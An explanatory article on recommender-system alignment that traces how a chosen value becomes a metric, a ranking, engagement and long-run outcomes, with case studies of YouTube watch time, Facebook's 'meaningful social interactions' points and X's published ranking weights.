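# How a recommender's metric leads from a chosen value to selected items, engagement and long-run outcomes

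## The four steps from a value to an outcome

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without that person typing a search. An item is anything the system can show, such as a post, a video, a song or a job advertisement. Recommender systems choose the posts in a Facebook feed, the videos on YouTube's home page and the suggestions in an online shop. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by researchers at universities and at companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, separates recommendation from search because a search engine responds to a query and personalises its results much less. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a broader definition that also covers the ordering of results after a user's search on an online platform (text in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*).

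The earliest recommenders asked people what they liked. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for filtering posts on the discussion forum Usenet, collected single-keystroke ratings and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. But few people would rate every post they read or film they watched, according to *Beyond Engagement*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI. Designers turned instead to things people did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. They then had to decide which behaviours to count and what each one was evidence of.

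The phrase "recommender alignment" came into use around 2019, by analogy with the wider problem of making AI systems act on the values of the people they serve. In a May 2019 forum post, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon called for work on aligning recommenders with users' values. A 2020 workshop paper by Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, *What are you optimizing for?*, named the "recommender alignment problem" and extended it to the goals of system designers and of society as a whole. Usage is still divided between alignment with users' values and alignment with these broader goals. For example, *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) contrasts research that tunes recommendations to each individual with its own method, which lets a news publisher pursue one editorial goal across all readers.

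### The model and its terms

Stray and colleagues describe a chain that runs in one direction:

value → metric → items → engagement → outcomes

A value leads to an outcome in four steps. People choose a metric to stand for the value, and the recommender uses that metric to select items. Users engage with some of those items, and the items they engage with shape outcomes over time.

Stray and colleagues use "value" to mean "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Safety, knowledge, privacy and connection are all values, and values can conflict. For example, the more freely people may speak on a platform, the more threatened others may feel there. A metric is a number that the system computes and tries to raise, or that people use to judge the system. Turning a value into a metric requires choosing a specific way to measure it, which is called operationalising the value.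 To operationalise safety, someone has to decide what counts as hate speech, and every available definition has side effects. The resulting metric is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly.

Engagement is behaviour during normal use of a platform, such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies, that designers believe correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The definition requires only that designers believe this, and they can be wrong. Survey answers do not count as engagement because answering surveys is not part of normal use. An outcome is a lasting state of users or society that the system may affect, such as well-being, what people know or how warmly they feel towards their political opponents.

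Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) distinguish four meanings of "the platform maximises clicks" in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, their report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The ranking software may use the estimated probability that a person clicks. A team may decide whether to launch a feature by its effect on clicks over a week or two. It may also have a target for six to twelve months, measured against a group of users who never received the new features. The company as a whole may have a headline goal, which is more likely to be revenue or daily active users than clicks. One company can pursue different numbers at each level, so a complaint about "the metric" is unclear unless the critic specifies the level.

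### A video app, followed through once

The team behind a video app wants its users to feel that their time was well spent. Server logs don't record that feeling, so the team uses minutes watched as its metric, reasoning that people abandon videos that bore them. Software then estimates how long a user would watch each candidate video and puts those with the longest estimates at the top of her screen. She skips some of the videos and watches others to the end, and the app records the minutes. One evening of this changes little, but after a year she might be a competent cook or short of sleep, and in either case have an opinion about whether the app was worth her time. The team cared about that opinion from the start, but none of these steps measured it.

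YouTube repeatedly changed its recommender's metric while the value behind it stayed roughly the same. In a 2021 account of the recommender, YouTube describes relying on clicks until it noticed in 2011 that a click did not mean a viewer had watched anything. Someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match could click on several promising thumbnails and find only fans talking about the match in their bedrooms. When the company added watch time in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%. Later it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it now counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five as "valued watchtime".

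### Terms that are easy to run together

People most often confuse the value with the metric, partly because they start calling a good metric by the value's name. Early news recommenders treated an item as valuable to the user if the user clicked on its headline. Partnership on AI writes that clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". The same metric can also stand for different values. Minutes watched might represent entertainment, learning or advertising revenue, and the number doesn't show which one the team had in mind. A simple way to tell a metric from a value is to imagine the metric rising for a bad reason. If minutes watched rose because more users had insomnia, the video team would not consider that a success, so minutes watched cannot be what the team values.

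Engagement is what people do and satisfaction is how they judge it, so learning about satisfaction usually requires asking them. For example, a person can watch a quarrel to the end and regret it. YouTube tells creators that its recommender has two separate goals, helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. A satisfaction survey is a better proxy for enjoyment than for knowledge. YouTube notes that some viewers may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company does not want to recommend it to them.

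Retention and well-being are harder to tell apart. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of users' active choice to use the platform, for example the number who open it on a given day. But people may choose to use a platform that they wish didn't exist, as an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students suggests. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) asked TikTok and Instagram users, with real money at stake, how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. The averages were $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the deactivation covered all participating students at their university, including themselves, users would instead pay an average of $24 to deactivate TikTok and $6 to deactivate Instagram. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, the most common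 reason for using it was fear of missing out.

The result comes only from students, and it concerns whole platforms rather than just their rankings. The answers about TikTok are also hard to reconcile, since 60% of its users put a negative price on its presence but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. And willingness to pay reflects people's preferences but does not measure their well-being. Still, a platform could have excellent retention among these students while many of them would rather be rid of it, and a retention metric would not show that.

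### The gap at each step

A step is misaligned when what it passes on differs from what the chosen value requires. Each of the four steps can be misaligned in a different way.

| Step | Gap | In the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a metric | The metric misses the value | Minutes watched count the same whether or not the viewer found them worthwhile |
| Selecting items | The ranking exploits the metric's errors | Videos that keep postponing a promised answer crowd the top of the screen |
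| Engaging | Engagement misreports what users value | A viewer watches a quarrel to the end and would rather not have seen it |
| Shaping outcomes | Accumulated engagement harms an outcome that each choice seemed to serve | Every late episode is enjoyable, and after a year the viewer is short of sleep |

A metric can mismeasure the value it is meant to capture even before a recommender uses it to rank items. Stray and colleagues give the example of using dwell time, the time a person spends on an item, to measure satisfaction. If older people read more slowly, dwell time will overstate their satisfaction, even when articles are picked at random.

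Ranking can give overrated items more than their share of the feed, even when the metric's errors average out to zero over the whole catalogue. The feed shows only the items with the highest scores, and an item can score highly either because it is valuable or because the metric overestimates its value. An internal Facebook analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues fits this. Posts with very high reach, especially those in the top one or two per cent, were more likely than average to be ones that survey respondents called "bad for the world", and less likely to be ones they called "good for the world". Reach also depends on how often people share a post, so ranking need not be the whole cause. Many of the workshop's participants had seen predicted engagement and quality diverge, though not everywhere, and YouTube reports no evidence that videos close to breaking its rules are more engaging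 on average than others.

The gap between engagement and what users value is distinct from the metric problem, though the two overlap when the metric counts clicks or minutes. Even if editors chose every video by hand, the team would be wrong to treat heavy viewing as proof that they had chosen well. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how far behaviour and stated wishes diverge. In the study, 806 Twitter users rated tweets that the engagement-based algorithm had picked for them alongside the newest tweets from accounts they followed. Twitter's own experiments had already found that the algorithm increased time on the platform. Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Both differences are small.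 Engagement was weak evidence of what these users wanted overall, and misleading evidence of which political tweets they wanted.

A long-run outcome can be harmed even if every earlier step goes right. A viewer may make what she considers good choices every evening, and say so when asked, yet be worse off after a year. This gap is the most serious of the four and has the weakest evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom shift well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. Vendrov and Nixon opened their post with claims about addiction and political radicalization, then added a note in 2021 conceding that the evidence tying concrete harms directly to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". An effect that experiments fail to find may be absent, or it may be too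 slow or too small to detect. Stray and colleagues count long-term well-being among the field's major open problems, because designers lack an agreed definition, a way to measure it in a running product, and a method for optimising anything over months or years.

### What the straight line leaves out

The chain leaves out two important arrows. One runs from the end back to the beginning. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes the process as a loop in which the algorithm learns from data on people's behaviour and decides what they see, which then changes their behaviour. For example, the video app uses a tired viewer's choices at midnight as evidence about what to offer her the next day. The other arrow runs from metrics to creators, who learn to make more of whatever the metric rewards.

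Both arrows also make the evidence harder to interpret. Milli and colleagues used the newest tweets from followed accounts as their baseline, but they acknowledge that the algorithm had probably influenced those too, because people write with its rewards in mind and follow accounts that it has shown them. Outcomes also have causes outside the chain, such as an app's layout, the friends a person has on it and the other platforms they use. Stray and colleagues warn that it is difficult to separate the recommender's effect from the rest. If the video app's users report feeling worse after a year, the team cannot tell from that alone which of the four steps failed, or whether any of them did.

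## Turning a value into a metric

The first step in the chain is to turn a value such as "safety" into a number that software can compute. A team names the value and the people who hold it, and defines the concept precisely enough that two strangers would mostly agree on whether a case fits. The team then chooses a data source, builds the measure, and checks the result against evidence that wasn't used to build it.

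The choice of whose value to measure can change the whole metric. Listeners on a music service may want familiar songs, while little-known artists want to be heard. In a 2020 workshop paper, Stray and colleagues reported that Spotify has used a definition that takes artists into account, under which a playlist is "fair" if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity. In a later synthesis, Stray and colleagues describe what a company can do once it has decided to favour a value, but they call making that decision in a way that accounts for everyone's needs a major open problem.

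### Political diversity, from an idea to a classifier

Suppose the operators of a news app want readers to understand political views other than their own. Stray and colleagues follow this case through a large company. The plan to recommend more diverse articles assumes that readers now see too little diversity and that seeing more would make them more tolerant. The evidence on both assumptions is mixed, and some readers may reject what they are shown, so the operators should test the idea on users before building anything.

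Designers also need to define diversity. Counting outlets is easy, but ten outlets can all print the same opinion. Partnership on AI describes a review of local news in which four outlets supplied 85 of the 100 articles ranked in the top five of a Des Moines feed. The reviewers called for more outlets but did not say how many would be enough.

Stray and colleagues choose a narrower idea, "productive" diversity, meaning disagreement that is ultimately constructive. The team writes a question for human raters, such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" Raters answer it for many lists of articles, and their answers label each list as a good or bad example. The team then uses the labelled lists to train a classifier, a program that predicts how raters would judge a new list.

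A recommender could show a user any of three lists about rent control. The first has five articles in favour. The second pairs a columnist who calls landlords parasites with one who calls tenants freeloaders. In the third, a tenant, a builder and an economist disagree about what happened in cities that tried it. Both the second and third lists would pass a simple count of viewpoints. Raters can tell them apart, but the classifier can learn the difference only if they do so consistently. In practice, "productive diversity" then means whatever these raters said yes to, so how they are chosen and instructed matters as much as the software.

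Diversity is also a property of a list, while many recommenders score one article at a time. Scoring whole lists is more complicated and takes more computation. The classifier will become less accurate as the news changes, so the team has to keep collecting new judgements and comparing them with the classifier's predictions. Even a perfect classifier would measure only what the app recommends. To learn whether readers have become more tolerant, the operators would have to measure something like affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

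### Behaviour, surveys and human labels

The diversity measure relies on the judgement of paid raters. A team could also use what people do or what they say when asked, and each source has its own weaknesses.

| Source | Quantity | Cost | Main sources of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Many orders of magnitude more than the other two | Little extra money, but a loss of privacy | Temptation, position on the screen, differences between users |
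| Surveys | Answers from a very small fraction of users | Users' patience, or payment for a panel | Who replies, the wording, the wish to look good |
| Human labels | As many as the budget allows | Raters' pay and sometimes their mental health | Choice of raters, disagreement, labels whose meaning shifts |

Some behaviour is deliberate feedback, such as a thumbs-down. But people who run recommenders told Partnership on AI that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust a control. Where users have stated no preferences, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests that the accounts they follow could indicate what they want in the long term. Data on follows is plentiful, though a recommender may have introduced users to many of those accounts.

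Companies can survey users about almost anything, including whether a post was worth their time. But responses are hard to get because people don't open an app to answer surveys, and asking too often makes them less likely to reply. Companies therefore use the few responses they get to train models that predict how everyone else would answer.

Labels work better for questions about the item than for questions about the person. A rater can judge whether a headline misleads but can't know whether a stranger's evening was well spent. Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan, all of which an editor can reasonably assess. Some teams now use language models as raters. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines that practice with the same measurement tests that apply to people.

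### Putting "time well spent" to the test

The tests of validity and reliability come from the social sciences, which have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapted them for software. Validity is how well a measure captures the intended concept, and reliability is how similar its results are in similar conditions. Both tests apply to the video app that uses minutes watched to measure time well spent.

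A measure has face validity if its results look plausible. Watch time plausibly scores a film watched to the end above a clip abandoned after four seconds, but it implausibly scores an app left playing beside a sleeping viewer higher still. A lack of face validity can rule out a measure, according to *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), but having it does not prove that the measure is valid.

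A measure has content validity if it covers every relevant part of the concept and nothing else. The team can't judge this until it has decided what "well spent" means. The phrase might cover enjoyment at the time, a lack of regret the next day and the worth of what the viewer gave up to watch. Minutes watched don't directly measure any of these. When people understand a concept in several ways, Jacobs and Wallach recommend stating which understanding the measure is for.

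To test convergent validity, the team compares its measure with validated measures of the same concept. It could ask viewers the next morning whether the evening was well spent, and check whether more minutes watched go with more positive answers. Comparing minutes with clicks would be a poor test, since compulsive use raises both. Jacobs and Wallach describe a similar problem in American courts, where different scores for the risk of reoffending probably agree because they all count arrests instead of crimes.

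A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't closely track things it isn't meant to measure. Minutes watched rise when videos get longer and when users lose their jobs. If the app's "time well spent" figure closely tracks unemployment, the team is probably measuring free time.

The team can check reliability in several ways. It can ask a viewer about the same evening twice, a few days apart (test-retest reliability), or ask the question in two different wordings (inter-item reliability). If it uses raters, it can check whether they agree (inter-rater reliability). Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. But sometimes an answer changes for a good reason. A viewer may think worse of her evening after failing the exam she should have been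 studying for.

Minutes watched would easily pass a reliability test, because the same log always gives the same total. But a highly reliable measure can still fail to reflect the chosen value. Even a measure that has passed every test may not remain valid, because its meaning changes when people start using it as a target, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

### Dwell time and the slow reader

A measure can also be more accurate for some people than for others. Jacobs and Wallach model each measurement as the true quantity plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, averaging many measurements removes them. But errors can depend on who is being measured. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so averaging the reported heights doesn't give a fair comparison between them.

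A news site that uses dwell time to measure satisfaction can mistake slow reading for satisfaction. Suppose one person reads 250 words a minute and another reads 150. The first finishes a 900-word article in 3.6 minutes. The second gets bored and stops after 600 words, which takes her 4 minutes. The site records the bored reader as more satisfied. It will overestimate how well it serves slow readers and may see no reason to improve.

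American health-care software shows how serious such an error can be. Some programs choose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, assuming that costs reflect needs. As Jacobs and Wallach recount, Black patients had cost less than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

The news site could divide each dwell time by the time that reader would normally need for the whole article. The fast reader then scores 1 and the slow reader 0.67, which puts them in the right order. Dividing by each reader's average dwell time would be riskier, since someone who abandons nearly everything would look normal. To test for unfairness, the site can survey fast and slow readers and compare the dwell times of people who report equal satisfaction. If the slow readers' times are longer, the metric overstates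 their satisfaction. The survey also needs checking, because demographic groups tend to answer questions differently, as Stray and colleagues note.

### Inferring value from many behaviours

A platform records dozens of behaviours, and someone has to decide how strongly each one indicates value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats this as a measurement problem. In its model, value is a hidden variable V that is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. The metric to maximise is the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did.

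To connect V with behaviour, the designer picks an anchor, one action whose meaning seems clear. The researchers worked with Twitter's notifications and chose the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value. A simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows. Let *r* be the share of unvalued notifications on which users press the button. Then among notifications that drew some behaviour *b*, such as a reply:

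P(V = 1 given *b*) = 1 − (share of *b* notifications with a press) / *r*

The researchers assumed that users value half of all notifications. If users press the button on 1% of notifications overall, *r* must be 2%. If they press it on only 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, the probability that they value one of those is 1 − 0.2/2, or 90%. (These percentages are invented for illustration.)

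The simple version fails because users often open a notification to find out what it is before asking for fewer like it. If 3% of clicked notifications drew a press, the formula would give a probability of −50% that the user valued a clicked notification. The researchers' simplest model, which ignored all links between behaviours, produced negative probabilities for almost every behaviour. A second model included the links where one behaviour requires another, such as a click before a reply. This removed most of the negative probabilities, but most behaviours still lowered the probability that the user valued the notification. The results became plausible only when the researchers also let the chance of a press depend on whether the user had opened or clicked the notification.

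The full model, fitted to three days of data from millions of users, estimated the probability of value at 0.65 after a click, 0.77 after watching a video and 0.93 after a reply. It also accounted for combinations that a fixed list of weights would not capture. A long period of activity in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen (0.91), but weaker evidence if they had clicked it while already in the app (0.64).

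These figures depend heavily on assumptions. To estimate how often people click on things they don't value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. The researchers warn that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, the model would count some of that attraction as value. The anchor, Twitter's "See less often" button, is also open to doubt, and Partnership on AI says it isn't obvious what pressing it will do. A notification that someone opens, regrets and never complains about can still count as valued.

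Milli, Belli and Hardt mainly tested whether their results matched their expectations, for example that a favourite should signal more value than a click. But they had revised the model because an earlier version did not match those expectations, so the agreement is weak support for it. A better test, which they mention but do not report, is whether the measure predicts what users say in surveys about the content they value. The method's main advantage is that the designer has to state what counts as value, which hand-picked weights can leave unstated.

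### From clicks to minutes to satisfaction

Ranking by clicks rewarded clickbait, because striking headlines drew clicks even when the content was disappointing. Yahoo and Facebook therefore added dwell time, reasoning that disappointed readers leave quickly. Facebook also compared the number of people who shared a post with the number who clicked on it. These measures were harder to game, but according to Stray and colleagues, hand-designed metrics usually can't capture even a fairly simple concept like clickbait. Facebook and Flipboard later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, and these worked better.

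YouTube replaced clicks with watch time. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, reconstructs the change from published interviews. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering leader at YouTube, sent his superiors an email headed "Watch time, and only watch time". He argued that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. This was a guess about people, and treating it as true by definition meant that no fall in viewers' happiness could count as evidence against the metric.

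The new metric removed the reward for clicks that weren't followed by viewing, and it gave engineers a clear target of a billion hours a day. In 2016 they found around 150 improvements, some of which raised watch time by as little as 0.2%. But *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (2022), a blog post by an author at a data-labelling firm, asserts that the metric led to longer videos for the sake of length. Stray and colleagues raise the worse possibility that moving from clicks to time reduces clickbait but increases addiction, which is harder to measure.

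YouTube sometimes made decisions that went against its watch-time metric. It stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a cooking pot. After three weeks, watch time in the affected group had fallen by half a per cent. After three months, it had risen above its old level, which Goodrow attributed to people finding more satisfying things to watch. A team that judged the change at three weeks by watch time alone would have reversed it.

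In 2015 YouTube began adding satisfaction surveys, having learned that people who watch for longer don't necessarily enjoy themselves more. Surveys can capture regret, which watch time doesn't measure. But few people answer them, those who do aren't representative of all viewers, and YouTube has to predict the responses of everyone else.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's change of metric in 2018 started from a claim about well-being. In December 2017 two of its researchers wrote that people can benefit from interacting with those they care about, but may feel worse when they only watch others. They cited research, including a review that linked passive use to envy and, in some circumstances, active use to feelings of connection. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced he was changing his product teams' goal from finding relevant content to "meaningful social interactions".

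Facebook also had a commercial reason. CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports, citing internal documents, that people were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017 and that the company wanted to act fast.

Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook would measure the interactions people "report to us as meaningful", using a survey panel of thousands. Inside the company, the metric was a points system. A version of CNN's report carried by the broadcaster KVIA gives the values for the first half of 2018:

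| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A "significant" comment needed at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. On these points alone, four insults of five different words each would score 120, at 30 points per comment, while a hundred likes would score 100, at 1 point per like. The measure has weak content validity because it counts interactions without measuring whether they did people any good.

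Facebook analysed experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many further posts people would write. The weights were therefore based at least partly on what kept people posting, which is different from both the value (well-being) and its stated definition (interactions that users found meaningful).

The fivefold weight for emoji became the most notorious part of the system. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that Facebook had used it in ranking since 2017. Before the big change, according to an account carried by Canal Meio, an employee asked whether the weight would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. Critics of the coverage were right that Facebook had not singled out anger for promotion. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* stressed that the weight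 applied to all the new reactions, and the Cato Institute noted that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Facebook's mistake was to treat every strong reaction as equally good.

*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, describes 2018 internal research that found posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality civic news. Facebook reduced the weight of "angry" and eventually set it to zero. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook's data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity on the platform stayed the same.

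Facebook published much less about whether the whole change achieved its purpose. The best-known figure is a 5% fall in time spent on Facebook, or about 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* points out that the fall came from a related change to video, not to the News Feed. The figure also shows only that Facebook accepted people spending less time on its product, and doesn't measure whether they felt better. As of 2020, Stray had found no public account of the effect on well-being, or even on the number of interactions that the survey panel called meaningful.

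### Who should choose the metric

Product teams usually choose the metric, because they know what the data can support and have to make the system work. But teams act on the problems they notice, and Stray and colleagues object that this favours issues affecting designers and their social circles, as well as the designers' own moral views.

Designers may also mean something different from users when both use the same word. Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners about recommenders on Chinese platforms that sell local services such as restaurant meals. The two groups approached fairness from different starting points. Practitioners also described efforts to protect privacy and earn trust that users considered insufficient. Thirty interviews about one kind of platform can't show how common such gaps are, but they show that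 a team can work hard on a value and still miss what its users mean by it.

Facebook asked panel members which content was meaningful to them, but users had no say in whether "meaningful interactions" should be the goal. Partnership on AI's post on choosing metrics calls this a flaw, but says it isn't clear how a platform would ask a billion people what the goal should be. Having a panel choose the goal is more practical. Its members can spend time learning about the options, as jurors do, and proposals for "digital juries" and citizens' assemblies follow this model. However, other users then have to accept decisions made by a few people whom someone else selected.

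The case for regulators setting the metric is strongest when a recommender affects people who don't use it. Driving directions that send traffic down a quiet street harm residents whom the app's satisfaction survey doesn't reach. The case is weaker for speech, because definitions of hate speech and misinformation are politically contested, and a government that set the metric would influence which lawful opinions people see. Regulators can take a smaller role by requiring outside audits of a metric the company chose.

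The most developed example of shared choice comes from a food charity that needed software to match surplus food from supermarkets with volunteer drivers and local food banks. Researchers worked with donors, drivers, recipients and the charity's staff to build a model of each participant's preferences. For each donation, the software used these models to vote on the participants' behalf under the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. According to Stray and colleagues, the researchers reported that the new system distributed food better and that people thought it fairer.

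Voting combines preferences, but it doesn't remove the conflict between them. Suppose a delivery could go to the nearest food bank, the poorest or the one that has waited longest. Drivers rank them nearest, longest-waiting, poorest, and recipients rank them in the reverse order. Under the Borda rule, with two points for a first place and one for a second, all three tie with two points. The nearest wins if the drivers' votes count double, and the poorest wins if the recipients' votes do. People have to decide how much each group's votes count before the vote, because the Borda rule doesn't set those weights.

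A charity's donors and drivers share the aim of getting food to people who need it, but users of a social network may not agree on what the network is for. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a similar dispute, over what fairness means. They say it is a disagreement about values and that people should debate it openly as one, because the mathematics of a metric hides it from the people it affects most.

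## Turning a metric into a ranking

A large platform can't examine its whole catalogue each time someone opens the app, so the software that applies the metric works in stages. Rules remove ineligible items, and a rough model picks hundreds or thousands of candidates. A larger model then predicts how the user would react to each candidate. A formula turns those predictions into a ranking score, and further rules adjust the order. Most of the detail here comes from X, formerly Twitter, because it publishes much of the code behind its main feed.

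### Moderation, candidates and predictions

Moderation determines which items are eligible, and platforms do it at different points. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a feed that leaves out rule-breaking posts from the start, while its *Facebook Video AI system* describes one that applies integrity checks after ranking. X does both, according to the description it published with its code in May (X, 2026). Before scoring, its software drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from people they have blocked. After scoring, it drops spam and gore. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, adds that the software selects 50 posts to show 35, so that late removals don't leave gaps in the feed. The blog post also counts 26 checks that apply to posts from strangers but not to posts from accounts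 the user follows. A spam filter that catches nearly all spam also hides some innocent posts, which does less harm when the posts come from strangers than when they come from friends.

Moderation can't replace a metric. Stray and colleagues point out that a rule against false news doesn't determine which true stories a recommender should show.

X gathers candidates from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from a search across all of X. For the search, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Meta narrows its candidates in a similar way. For Facebook Video, a lightweight model picks about 1,000 videos and the system scores the top 200. For short videos, Meta's *Facebook Reels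 AI system* gives a range of only 10 to 100 videos.

Later stages cannot recover an item that this one discards. If the search favours posts like those a user has clicked before, even a careful formula will only rank similar posts. A team can test for this by taking a random sample of discarded items, scoring them with the full ranking model and having people rate those that score well.

The larger model then estimates a probability for each action the user might take. X's description lists 15 actions, including liking, replying, following the author and reporting the post, while the code contains about sixty predictions, according to the blog post. Meta's lists include the probability that someone will screenshot a post or watch a video for more than 30 seconds. Such a model is usually checked for calibration, which means that users should like about one in ten of the posts with a predicted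 like probability of 10%. But even a perfectly calibrated model only forecasts behaviour, so it can correctly predict that a user will reply to a post she would rather not have seen.

### The value formula

The value formula multiplies the probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

ranking score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Designers give positive weights to actions they consider good signs and negative weights to actions such as muting. Some platforms also add terms for predicted survey answers.

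In 2023 Twitter became the first major social media platform to release its formula, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. Twitter had to publish the weights separately because its staff changed them often and stored them outside the code. The trade site Social Media Today listed them at the time. In late summer 2026 it reported the weights that a Business Insider journalist had found in X's newer code. The latest figures, from about the start of December 2026, come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with Anthropic's Claude.

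| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, late summer 2026 | X, about December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – | – |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Following the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43 | −55.72 |
| Mute | – | −59 | −58.8 |
| Block | – | −31 | −31.2 |
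| Report | – | −234 | −234 |

A dash means only that the accounts cited here give no figure. The accounts also disagree about the weight of a reply in 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, puts it at 27 times the weight of a retweet, not 13.5. The higher figure may come from an earlier version of the file, which Twitter changed soon after releasing it, or from confusing retweets with likes, since 13.5 is 27 times the weight of a *like*.

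As the blog post explains, the report weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report the post. The formula doesn't count reports that other people have already made. Readers of the 2026 code were therefore wrong to divide the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly affect the score without a large weight. If the predicted chance of a report is one in 10,000, the post's score falls by 0.0234, about as much as a 5% chance of a like adds.

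An action's effect on the ranking depends on both its weight and how much its predicted probability varies between candidates, so a list of weights doesn't show which actions matter most. An action with a weight of 20 has no effect on the order if every candidate has the same predicted chance of receiving it. A change in score also doesn't necessarily change reach by the same factor. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and Narayanan warned that the gain in reach could be smaller or larger than that.

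The 2023 formula apparently didn't use predictions of how long someone would pause over a tweet. Narayanan welcomed this, arguing that rewarding pauses promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. X's newer code does reward them. The blog post found a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, described new models meant to predict viewing time better and to identify posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presented this as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X had not explained how it would introduce the models or how much they would count beside the existing signals. Without the weights, nobody outside the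 company can tell how large the change was.

### How a weight chooses between two posts

Suppose a formula has only two terms, and a like has a weight of 1. Post A is a photograph of a friend's new kitchen, with a like probability of 0.10 and a reply probability of 0.01. Post B claims that people who remodel kitchens are ruining the housing market. Its like probability is 0.04 and its reply probability is 0.06. If a reply has weight *w*, the scores are:

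A = 0.10 + 0.01*w*

B = 0.04 + 0.06*w*

A and B score the same when 0.06 = 0.05*w*, so B ranks above A once a reply weighs more than 1.2 times as much as a like. In the table, a reply weighed 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and ten times as much in late summer 2026. Either ratio would put B far ahead.

Even if the predicted probabilities for both posts are exactly right, the designer still has to decide how much a reply is worth compared with a like. No setting is neutral, since equal weights put A first and leaving replies out treats them as worth nothing. A team that thinks of weights as technical settings will probably adjust them until some business figure rises, and so choose a value without discussing it. It could instead rank one day's candidates under several sets of weights, find the posts that change places, and ask people which version of the feed better serves the value it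 started with.

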